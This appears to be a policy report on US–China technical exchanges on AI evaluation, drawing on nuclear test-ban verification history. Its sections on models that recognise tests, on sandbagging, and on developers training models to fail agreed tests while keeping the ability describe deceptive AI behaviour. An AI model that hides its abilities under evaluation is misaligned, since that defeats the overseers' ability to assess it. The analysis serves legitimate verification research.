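At a Brookings event on 6 October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment listed topics on which technical exchanges could improve safety without binding either country (China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026). They included how to test a system that behaves differently when it recognises a test, and how to build sandboxes (sealed testing environments) that actually contain a model. Both topics appear in some form in the Singapore priorities, which Chinese scientists helped write five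 months earlier. Kyle Chan of Brookings said at the same event that an official dialogue still matters because it gives the Chinese side a "green light from the top" to start talking.

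## Would official exchanges add anything to published research?

Official exchanges would probably add a little to published research, mostly answers to questions that papers leave open. They would add few new techniques, because both governments would withhold the valuable ones. Publishing more could achieve much of what the exchanges would, at lower risk.

### The case for staying at home

One reason to doubt that official exchanges would add much is that a lot of the material is already public. A Chinese evaluator can download Inspect, the British test software, and run it with ExploitBench or CAISI's version of the Cybench hacking tasks. Developers publish system cards, which describe how they tested a model, and the British institute, AISI, publishes its own findings. Comparing two governments' results may take only an afternoon of reading. For example, CAISI judged the hacking ability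 of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, and AISI reached the same conclusion on its narrow cyber tasks.

On this view, information is kept out of the public record for a reason. Some tests are classified, and others would stop working if they were public. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that in October Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry test it built with CAISI, but kept the 600 questions private because models learn widely distributed tests. US officials could therefore tell their Chinese counterparts only what is already public without leaking.

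This is a good argument against exchanging test questions or unreleased scores, but it assumes that somebody decided to withhold everything that isn't public. Often nobody had time to write it up. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), notes that developers write their model reports on aggressive commercial schedules and frequently omit basic details of method. CAISI has far fewer people than they do. In May it promised an in-depth description of PortBench, its private programming test, but about ten weeks later its report on GLM-5.2 still described the test in two sentences. The order to stop publishing may have contributed, but so may a shortage of staff.

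### Rebuilding one report

CAISI's GLM-5.2 report is a fair test of the sceptic's claim, because it is detailed and anyone can download the model.

| Part of the report | What CAISI published | Could a Chinese tester repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the model | Public weights, the compressed version used, the developer's recommended settings | Yes |
| Maths competition problems | Sources of the problems and the exact prompt, without which scores fell by 5–10% | Yes |
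| CTF-Archive hacking exercises | 285 public exercises, standard agent software, a budget for each | Yes |
| ExploitBench browser attacks | A public test and a limit of 300 messages, run on CAISI's own version of the software | Roughly |
| PortBench programming test | Two sentences and a budget | No |
| Hijacking and misuse tests | Descriptions only, since the tasks are private | No |
| American scores for comparison | Results with the developers' external safeguards switched off | No |
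| Overall ability score | The formula, and the number of benchmarks (15) and models (35) behind it | In part |

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for presenting test results, separates the settings a reader needs to rerun a test from the goals, scoring rules and known limits they need to interpret its score. CAISI explains its hijacking test well, but nobody outside CAISI can run it. ExploitBench is nearly the reverse, since it is easier to rerun than to interpret.

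CAISI gives GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score as 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9 points. It does not state how many attempts the model had or how it calculated the error, but a reader can try to work out both. The usual formula for the standard error of a success rate *p* over *n* independent tries is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the 285 hacking exercises, where GLM-5.2 scored 39.3%, one attempt at each gives the 2.9 points that CAISI reports. ExploitBench has 656 flags, 16 for each of 41 browser flaws. Counting each flag as a try, the formula gives an error of 1.6 points for one attempt at each flaw and 0.9 for three. Three attempts also match the errors that CAISI reports for the three American models it ran on the same test.

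CAISI therefore probably gave each model three attempts and counted every flag as an independent try. If so, its error of 0.9 points is too small. The flags follow the stages of an attack, so a model that cannot trigger a flaw is unlikely to win the flags for controlling the browser. If the 16 flags for each flaw were always won or lost together, the error would be about 3.7 points. The 2.6-point gap between this score and the joint assessment's 24% looks real if the error is 0.9 points, but it could easily be chance if the true error is several points.

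All of this is a guess based on a few published numbers. Someone at CAISI could confirm or correct it in one email, but a Chinese tester currently has no official channel for asking.

### What publications leave out

Published research tends to leave out failed methods, practical knowledge about elicitation, how results lead to decisions, which methods each government trusts, and whom to contact with questions. Some of these could be much easier for officials to share than others.

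Researchers seldom write up a test that didn't work, so another team can waste months on the same idea. An exception is NIST's account of how models cheat in CAISI's evaluations, in which NIST advises other evaluators to read the transcripts, close loopholes in the tasks, and agree on what an agent may use. Officials could share more such failures, except when a test failed because a new model solved everything in it. Americans might learn as much as they shared, because Chinese testers have had their own failures.

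Elicitation know-how is harder to share. A paper may list the final settings but omit the twenty tried before them. *EvalCards* (2025), another proposal for better reporting, notes that scores can vary significantly with the prompt and asks evaluators to publish the prompting set-up behind each score, which many don't do. McCaslin and colleagues add that developers sometimes change a public test without clearly explaining how. Even CAISI can only say that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, are "likely" lower than other evaluators' because of differences in prompts, software and budgets.

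Officials would withhold the most valuable elicitation know-how because it could also advance capabilities. They could swap ordinary troubleshooting advice, such as reproducing a developer's published scores before trusting your own set-up. But CAISI has already published that it did this with GLM-5.2, so the sceptic is mostly right about elicitation.

The largest gap in the public record is how evaluation results lead to decisions. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out, how long reviewers had before release, and whether they disagreed. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report covers none of this, partly because CAISI does not decide on releases. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that by early August the White House had a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models but had not disclosed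 its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

An official could say who receives a test result, how long the review takes, and whether a bad result has ever delayed a release, without revealing any threshold. A Chinese official could explain what happens to a model that fails its security assessment. The testers may not know these answers, so somebody from the White House or the Cyberspace Administration of China would have to attend. It would also be politically difficult for American officials to tell Beijing how the administration restricts access to advanced models before answering the five Democratic senators who asked about this on 3 August.

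Official exchanges would make it easier for each government to tell the other which published methods it trusts. CAISI and the Chinese institutes can read each other's papers without learning whether the other government would accept a score produced by the same methods. Suspicion makes guessing unreliable. CAISI's 2025 report on DeepSeek described Chinese models as "adversary AI", according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025), so a Chinese reader may discount even its sound measurements. An American reader has different reasons to be wary of tests by CAICT, the institute linked to China's industry ministry. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes tests in which CAICT rated nine of 15 Chinese models as medium risk. CAICT's tests have also found high risks, but most of its reported results are anonymous.

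A statement such as "we would accept a result from this public test, run with these settings" reveals almost nothing, but the other side would have little reason to rely on it if it came from an office that cannot speak for its government.

Naming a contact is simple, apart from the counterintelligence precautions. The contact should be a technical employee rather than a director, since CAISI lost two directors this year. Most questions would be as routine as the one about ExploitBench, and therefore easy to clear. Without a contact, a reader who finds an apparent error can only publish a complaint, which the other side may take as an attack.

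### After CAISI stopped publishing

The halt to CAISI's assessments makes an exchange more valuable as a source of current information about testing methods. Chinese testers can compare their methods with those in the GLM-5.2 report, but without new reports, they will soon be able to study only how CAISI tested older models.

The halt on publishing also makes US officials less likely to share much in an exchange, since officials who won't let the American public read an assessment are unlikely to brief a rival on one. After the order became known, analysts expected CAISI to stop sharing its findings with the public and other researchers if security agencies gained more control, according to the Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. That would rule out an exchange of results more clearly than an exchange about methods, because the reported order concerned assessments of models.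 An official could dislike public rankings and have no objection to a private discussion of error bars.

DualChem suggests that some work on methods can still be published. Scale released its findings four months after the order, though the questions stayed private. The roughly 30 models tested answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose. But this was a company's announcement, so it does not show that CAISI is free to publish under its own name.

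A private exchange during the halt would also look bad in Washington, where few people would defend giving Chinese evaluators briefings that American researchers and legislators did not receive. The administration may need to let CAISI publish again before talks with CnAISDA's members can begin.

### Publishing more instead

Both sides could publish more instead of meeting. Sharing public documents would not require visas, security briefings or export licences. Testers in Singapore or Kenya would also benefit, and outsiders could point out mistakes.

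CAISI could begin by releasing its version of the ExploitBench software, along with the number of attempts and the formula for the error. It could finish the description of PortBench while keeping the programming tasks private. CAICT could attach names to its risk ratings, or at least publish the scoring rules. Both could adopt McCaslin and colleagues' three-page reporting template.

Some evaluation details are too dangerous to publish. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving these to an independent third party, such as an AI safety institute, and including that party's statement in the published report. This works well inside one country, but it would be hard to find a third party that both the United States and China trust with the details. The British institute is too close to CAISI. Singapore might be acceptable, since it has hosted scientists from both countries, but both governments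 would probably reject any third party for the most sensitive tests.

Publishing has two weaknesses that more effort won't remove. First, even a very detailed report may not let outsiders repeat a result, as McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge, because the tester may have used a private model, software or test. Second, people are more guarded in public. CAICT has a reason to keep names out of reports that its own industry will read, and an American evaluator who admits a mistake in print may see it quoted in a congressional hearing.

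Publishing more is still the better first step, because it costs less and works even if the dialogue collapses. A few scheduled calls could then address what readers didn't understand, and each side would learn from the questions what to include in its next report.

### How anyone would know that an exchange had helped

The clearest evidence that official exchanges add something would be a corrected result, like the maths score that Singapore's team corrected in the 2024 joint exercise. If a Chinese institute asked about the ExploitBench error, even a one-line correction from CAISI would be a similar success.

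Exchanges would also add something if they led either side to change its tests. For example, CAISI could start reporting how often models wrongly refuse harmless questions, as Chinese assessors must, or a Chinese institute could start measuring how often hijacking attacks succeed, as CAISI does.

Either body might have made such a change anyway after reading the other's papers. To help tell whether the exchange caused a change, each could list the changes it already planned before the first meeting. Each could also predict, before and after the exchange, the score the other will give a new open-weight model. If the predictions became more accurate, each would have learned something about how the other tests.

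Outsiders would need written evidence that an exchange was useful. They never got anything in writing about the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions. The number of meetings or an official's remark that the talks were useful would prove nothing. If a testing exchange ran for a year and neither body could name a test it had changed or a number it had corrected, CAISI's staff would have spent the time better writing up PortBench.

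## Could shared test methods help to verify a later agreement?

Shared test methods could help to verify an agreement that limits the capabilities of AI models, but only for the models that each country presents for testing. Governments would need other means to find hidden models and to confirm that companies release the same model that testers examined. The best precedent is from the 1980s, when the United States and the Soviet Union eased a nuclear dispute by measuring each other's explosions.

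The two governments have not agreed on any limit of this kind. According to War on the Rocks (2026), an American website on defence policy, the AI dialogue and incident channel announced in September have no means of verification or enforcement. They are closer to the Cold War hotline, which helped rivals avoid misunderstandings but did not restrain either side. In a July speech that MIRI quotes, Xi called for "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems", but he did not offer to let foreigners test or inspect anything.

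### Why a limit might need a shared test

Suppose the two governments agreed that no company may publish the weights of a model that gives beginners substantial help in making a pathogen. The argument for working on test methods beforehand has three steps:

1. The limit needs a measurable threshold. "Substantial help" could mean almost anything until the governments decide how much better beginners may do with the model than without it.
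2. The threshold needs a test that both sides accept. If CAISI found a Chinese model over the threshold and a Chinese institute found it under, each government would believe its own testers.
3. Acceptance needs earlier joint work. Testers who have measured the same model and traced their disagreements know how far apart their results usually are, so they can judge whether a new gap is suspicious.

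Governments could avoid the need for a test by limiting computing power instead of what models can do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would prohibit large training runs and check compliance by monitoring chips and data centres. An amount of computing is easier to define than "substantial help", but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Baker, Kulp and colleagues warn in a RAND working paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), that a cap on computing and a maximum test score can both miss what policymakers wanted to prevent. Shared tests therefore matter most for an agreement about particular abilities, such as help with weapons.

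Such an agreement would also need a threshold that both governments can see, which rules out the classified American cyber benchmark.

### The dispute over nuclear yields

In July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and that Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but the Defense Secretary insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations could have monitored any of these limits, so the final limit probably reflected what American weapons designers wanted.

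The United States measured Soviet tests from outside the Soviet Union. Seismologists averaged the shock waves recorded at many stations into a magnitude *M*, then worked out the yield *q* from the formula

*M* = *A* + *B* log *q* + correction

They took *A* and *B* from past explosions of known yield, mostly in Nevada. Hot rock under Nevada weakens the waves, while the rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits them well, so without the correction the formula overestimates the size of Soviet explosions. The Nevada formula had once given 300 kilotons for an American test in Alaska that was really 80.

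In 1977 the US Air Force's scientific reviewers accepted that estimates of the size of Soviet tests needed a correction, but they recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested, to avoid underestimating any explosion. This could make legal tests near the 150-kiloton limit look illegal, and between 1981 and 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Van der Vink and Paine write that, with the best estimate of the correction, the Soviet results were within the scatter expected from tests at or below the limit.

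Data from a few Soviet explosions of known yield would have settled what the correction should be. The treaty provided for an exchange of such data, but only after ratification. Some senators were reluctant to ratify because they doubted the measurements, and the two governments did not exchange the data until June 1988.

President Reagan wanted a different method, called CORRTEX. Engineers lower an electrical cable down a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The expanding shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. The administration claimed that CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, compared with a factor of 2 for distant seismic stations. *Test ban compliance*, a *Science* article from that period, also treats remote seismic estimates as too inaccurate to verify the treaty.

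### The Joint Verification Experiment

Specialists from the American and Soviet weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*. The two sides agreed to explode one bomb in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, with both countries measuring each explosion on site. Their foreign ministers, George Shultz and Eduard Shevardnadze, signed the agreement in 1988.

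The Nevada test came first. The Washington Post reported that CORRTEX had measured 155 to 163 kilotons, above the 150-kiloton limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations, the kind of instrument the Americans had called unreliable, had measured 140. The American ambassador to the talks said that neither side had a problem with the test. That was reasonable, since a method with an error of 30% will sometimes read above 150 for a legal explosion. For the Soviet test on 14 September, *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* (Sykes and Ekstrom, 1989) gives a yield of 113 kilotons, calculated from seismic waves alone.

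The US Senate approved the treaty on 25 September 1990, after negotiators had written new verification rules, and ratification followed on 11 December. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) attributes this to the experiment's success. Under the new rules, the two countries exchanged data and used seismic monitoring for tests planned above 50 kilotons.

Van der Vink and Paine are more sceptical, arguing that the real American dispute was about whether to restrict testing at all, and that officials exaggerated the uncertainty to delay a complete ban. Paine had a stake in the dispute because he worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had installed its own seismic stations in the Soviet Union. But a Pentagon official who had just left the Reagan administration wrote in 1988 that some of his colleagues liked CORRTEX for its limitations. It cannot detect secret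 tests, so discussing it took up time that could have gone to a total ban.

An AI testing exchange could be misused in the same way. A government that did not want limits could keep saying that the science of evaluation was not ready, and it would usually have some evidence. The nuclear case also shows that restraint does not require an accepted test. Both countries said they were observing the 150-kiloton limit for 14 years before ratification, while conducting about 500 tests between them, but they had no way to settle accusations of violations.

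### The seismologists' group

The complete nuclear test ban offers a model for working on methods before a treaty exists. According to a progress report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991), the Conference's predecessor, to which both superpowers belonged, decided on 22 July 1976 to set up the Group of Scientific Experts. Sweden had submitted papers on cooperative monitoring that March, as Console recalls in *The GSE Story*. The group was to work out how countries could jointly detect and identify underground explosions, although governments had not yet agreed to ban them.

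By August 1991 the group, then chaired by Ola Dahlman of Sweden, had held 32 formal sessions, about two a year. It also ran worldwide trials of its designs, and the third trial began full operation on 1 January 1995. Ringdal (1996) wrote that seismic monitoring was the most developed of the four technologies planned for the test ban, largely because of the group. He was judging his own work, since he had been the group's scientific secretary for all twenty years, according to NORSAR, the Norwegian research institute he once directed. Still, when governments opened the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty for signature in 1996, they could build its monitoring system on earlier work.

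An AI version of the seismologists' group could bring together testers from CAISI, the Chinese institutes and a few other countries, with permission to design methods but not to negotiate. Unlike the seismologists, the testers would have to agree on how to write and calibrate new tests, because AI tests soon become too easy, whereas the rock under Kazakhstan stays the same for decades.

### What a test leaves out

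Seismometers around the world detect a 150-kiloton explosion whether or not the country responsible wants them to, but a model in a private data centre produces no such signal. Until the developer releases the model, outsiders depend on what the developer chooses to present.

Baker and colleagues divide the verification of AI rules into four questions:

- Did the developer make the declared models in the way it claims?
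- Do those models have the required properties?
- Is all the computing in known data centres accounted for?
- Are there any hidden data centres?

Evaluation addresses only the question about properties. As Baker and colleagues note, testers could have a perfect set of tests and still be unaware of hidden models. They also point out that a cheat will choose the part of the system where detection is least likely, so the overall chance of catching a violation is about the same as the chance at that point. Suppose, using invented figures, that testers would recognise 90% of the dangerous models presented to them and inspectors would find 30% of hidden data centres. A government that wanted to cheat would hide a data centre and face a 30% risk of detection. Improving the tests until they caught 99% of dangerous models would not change that risk.

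The model a developer gives to testers can also differ from the one people use. Scher and Thiergart (2024) observe in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that developers often modify a model after giving it to outside testers and before releasing it. Most of these changes are probably innocent, but a verifier would have to know what they were.

### Models that recognise a test

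A model may also perform below its ability on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) distinguishes sandbagging that a developer builds in from sandbagging that emerges from the model's own learned objectives. Under a treaty, the first would be cheating by the developer or its government, while the second could mislead the developer as well.

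Recent models are fairly good at telling tests from ordinary use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the closed-model developers did best. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models it covers.

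These results show what models can recognise, but not what they do about it. Li and colleagues asked their models directly, and a model that can answer when asked may never consider the question during a real test. Some of the apparent skill also depended on who had written the transcript, because every model judged conversations with Claude to be more like real use, and Li and colleagues corrected their scores for this.

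The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. It also cites Anthropic's report that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. A rival government is unlikely to vouch for a model under conditions in which a cooperative evaluator would not.

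Sandbagging is a more serious problem than the error in seismic estimates, because a cheat can control it. With the factor-of-2 uncertainty of the 1970s, a 300-kiloton explosion had only about 1 chance in 40 of measuring 150 or less, and was equally likely to measure 600 or more, so a country could not count on the error to hide a large test. Seismologists could also reduce random error by combining independent methods. Three methods, each accurate to a factor of 2, are together accurate to a factor of about 1.5 (2^(1/√3)). If a developer has trained a model to do badly whenever it is tested, combining three test methods will not help, because all three will be wrong in the same direction.

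Further training is a partial remedy when models hide their abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that testers could not reliably identify models that their colleagues had trained to hide abilities, but that a little more training brought the abilities back. This method requires testers to modify the model, which they can already do with open-weight models. For a closed American model, Washington would have to give Chinese testers access that it has strong reasons to refuse.

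### How other checks could fill the gaps

Researchers have proposed a check for each thing that testing leaves open.

| Open question | Proposed checks | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tested model the one in use? | Secure chips that record a digital fingerprint of the model during testing and again in use | A government might be able to break the chips' security |
| Can testers examine a model fully without being able to steal it? | A data centre that both sides trust, with inspectors or jointly built testing software | Both sides must be convinced that nothing leaks |
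| Are known data centres doing undeclared work? | Network taps, power sensors, repeating a sample of the declared work | Much of the technology needs years of development |
| Are there hidden data centres? | Chip tracking, satellites, whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |

Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that reliable fingerprinting was one to four years away. Until it works, testers could repeat some tests on the public version of a model to see whether it performs like the one they examined earlier. This cheap method would work for an American chatbot that Chinese testers can access, but not for a model that a company uses only internally.

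*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matches the record. Undeclared sites are outside the proposal's scope and would need other methods.

Undeclared sites are probably the hardest problem. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight verification proposals and conclude that monitoring known sites and tracking new chips should keep working as the computing needed for a dangerous model falls, but finding hidden sites will not. Satellites can reliably spot facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organisation, has located sites housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI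 chips and traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Epoch looked only for large sites, so a determined search would find more, but many chips could still be hidden. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) investigates whether states could hide data centres underwater.

Inspections would raise an old political difficulty. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how Soviet objections to on-site inspection obstructed arms control for years, and how the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and seismographs instead. It suggests limiting AI inspections to the largest sites, where inspectors could check a few randomly chosen chips for tampering. A government's refusal need not be permanent, since by 1988 the Soviet Union was letting American engineers lower cables beside its bombs.

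Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start soonest, because they need no new technology. Hardware checks would be easier to evade until engineers solve many problems. Testers from CAISI and the Chinese institutes can do little about either, but their expertise is relevant to designing tests. Scher and Thiergart describe making tests secure as a mostly narrow engineering task, and ensuring they measure the right thing as a long scientific effort. An exchange about methods could begin that scientific work now, without giving either side access to the other's data centres.

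### Would developers train models to pass?

One objection is that developers will train their models to pass any test that two governments agree on. If the agreement limits an ability, passing means scoring low, so a developer who knew the tasks could teach a model to fail them while keeping the underlying skill.

Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem. According to van der Vink and Paine, putting a bomb at one end of its canister could change CORRTEX's yield measurement by a factor of three or four. The method was public, and its accuracy depended on strict conditions for placing the bomb and the cable. AI testers could likewise publish their method and set conditions that make the results hard to manipulate. For instance, they could choose the tasks themselves, write new ones each time and reserve the right to train the model further.

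New tasks can make tests unfair, because one set may be harder than the last. Testers could calibrate each set on an open-weight model that both sides have already measured in a parallel test. If that model usually solves 40% of the tasks but solves only 20% of the new set, the new set is harder and the testers can adjust for it. Explosions of known yield are used in roughly the same way to calibrate seismic estimates. Calibration would work least well in tests of the newest closed models, where it matters most, because open-weight models trail the American frontier and may solve none of the tasks hard enough to challenge those models.

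Secret tasks also require trust. If CAISI judged a Chinese model too dangerous, its developer would want to see the questions. CAISI could show them afterwards if they were ordinary hacking exercises, but not if they were detailed questions about pathogens. Scher and Thiergart suggest that rivals might jointly build an AI system to run sensitive tests and report only the result, but both governments would first have to trust that system.

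An agreement should encourage some kinds of training to pass its tests. If a developer removes a model's ability to help with pathogens so that the model can be released, the developer has complied. Testers would have to distinguish an ability that the developer removed from one it hid. Further training gives them some evidence, because a hidden ability tends to return quickly. But Taylor and colleagues found that models whose abilities haven't been hidden sometimes improve with extra training too, so a sudden rise in the score would justify an inquiry but wouldn't prove cheating.
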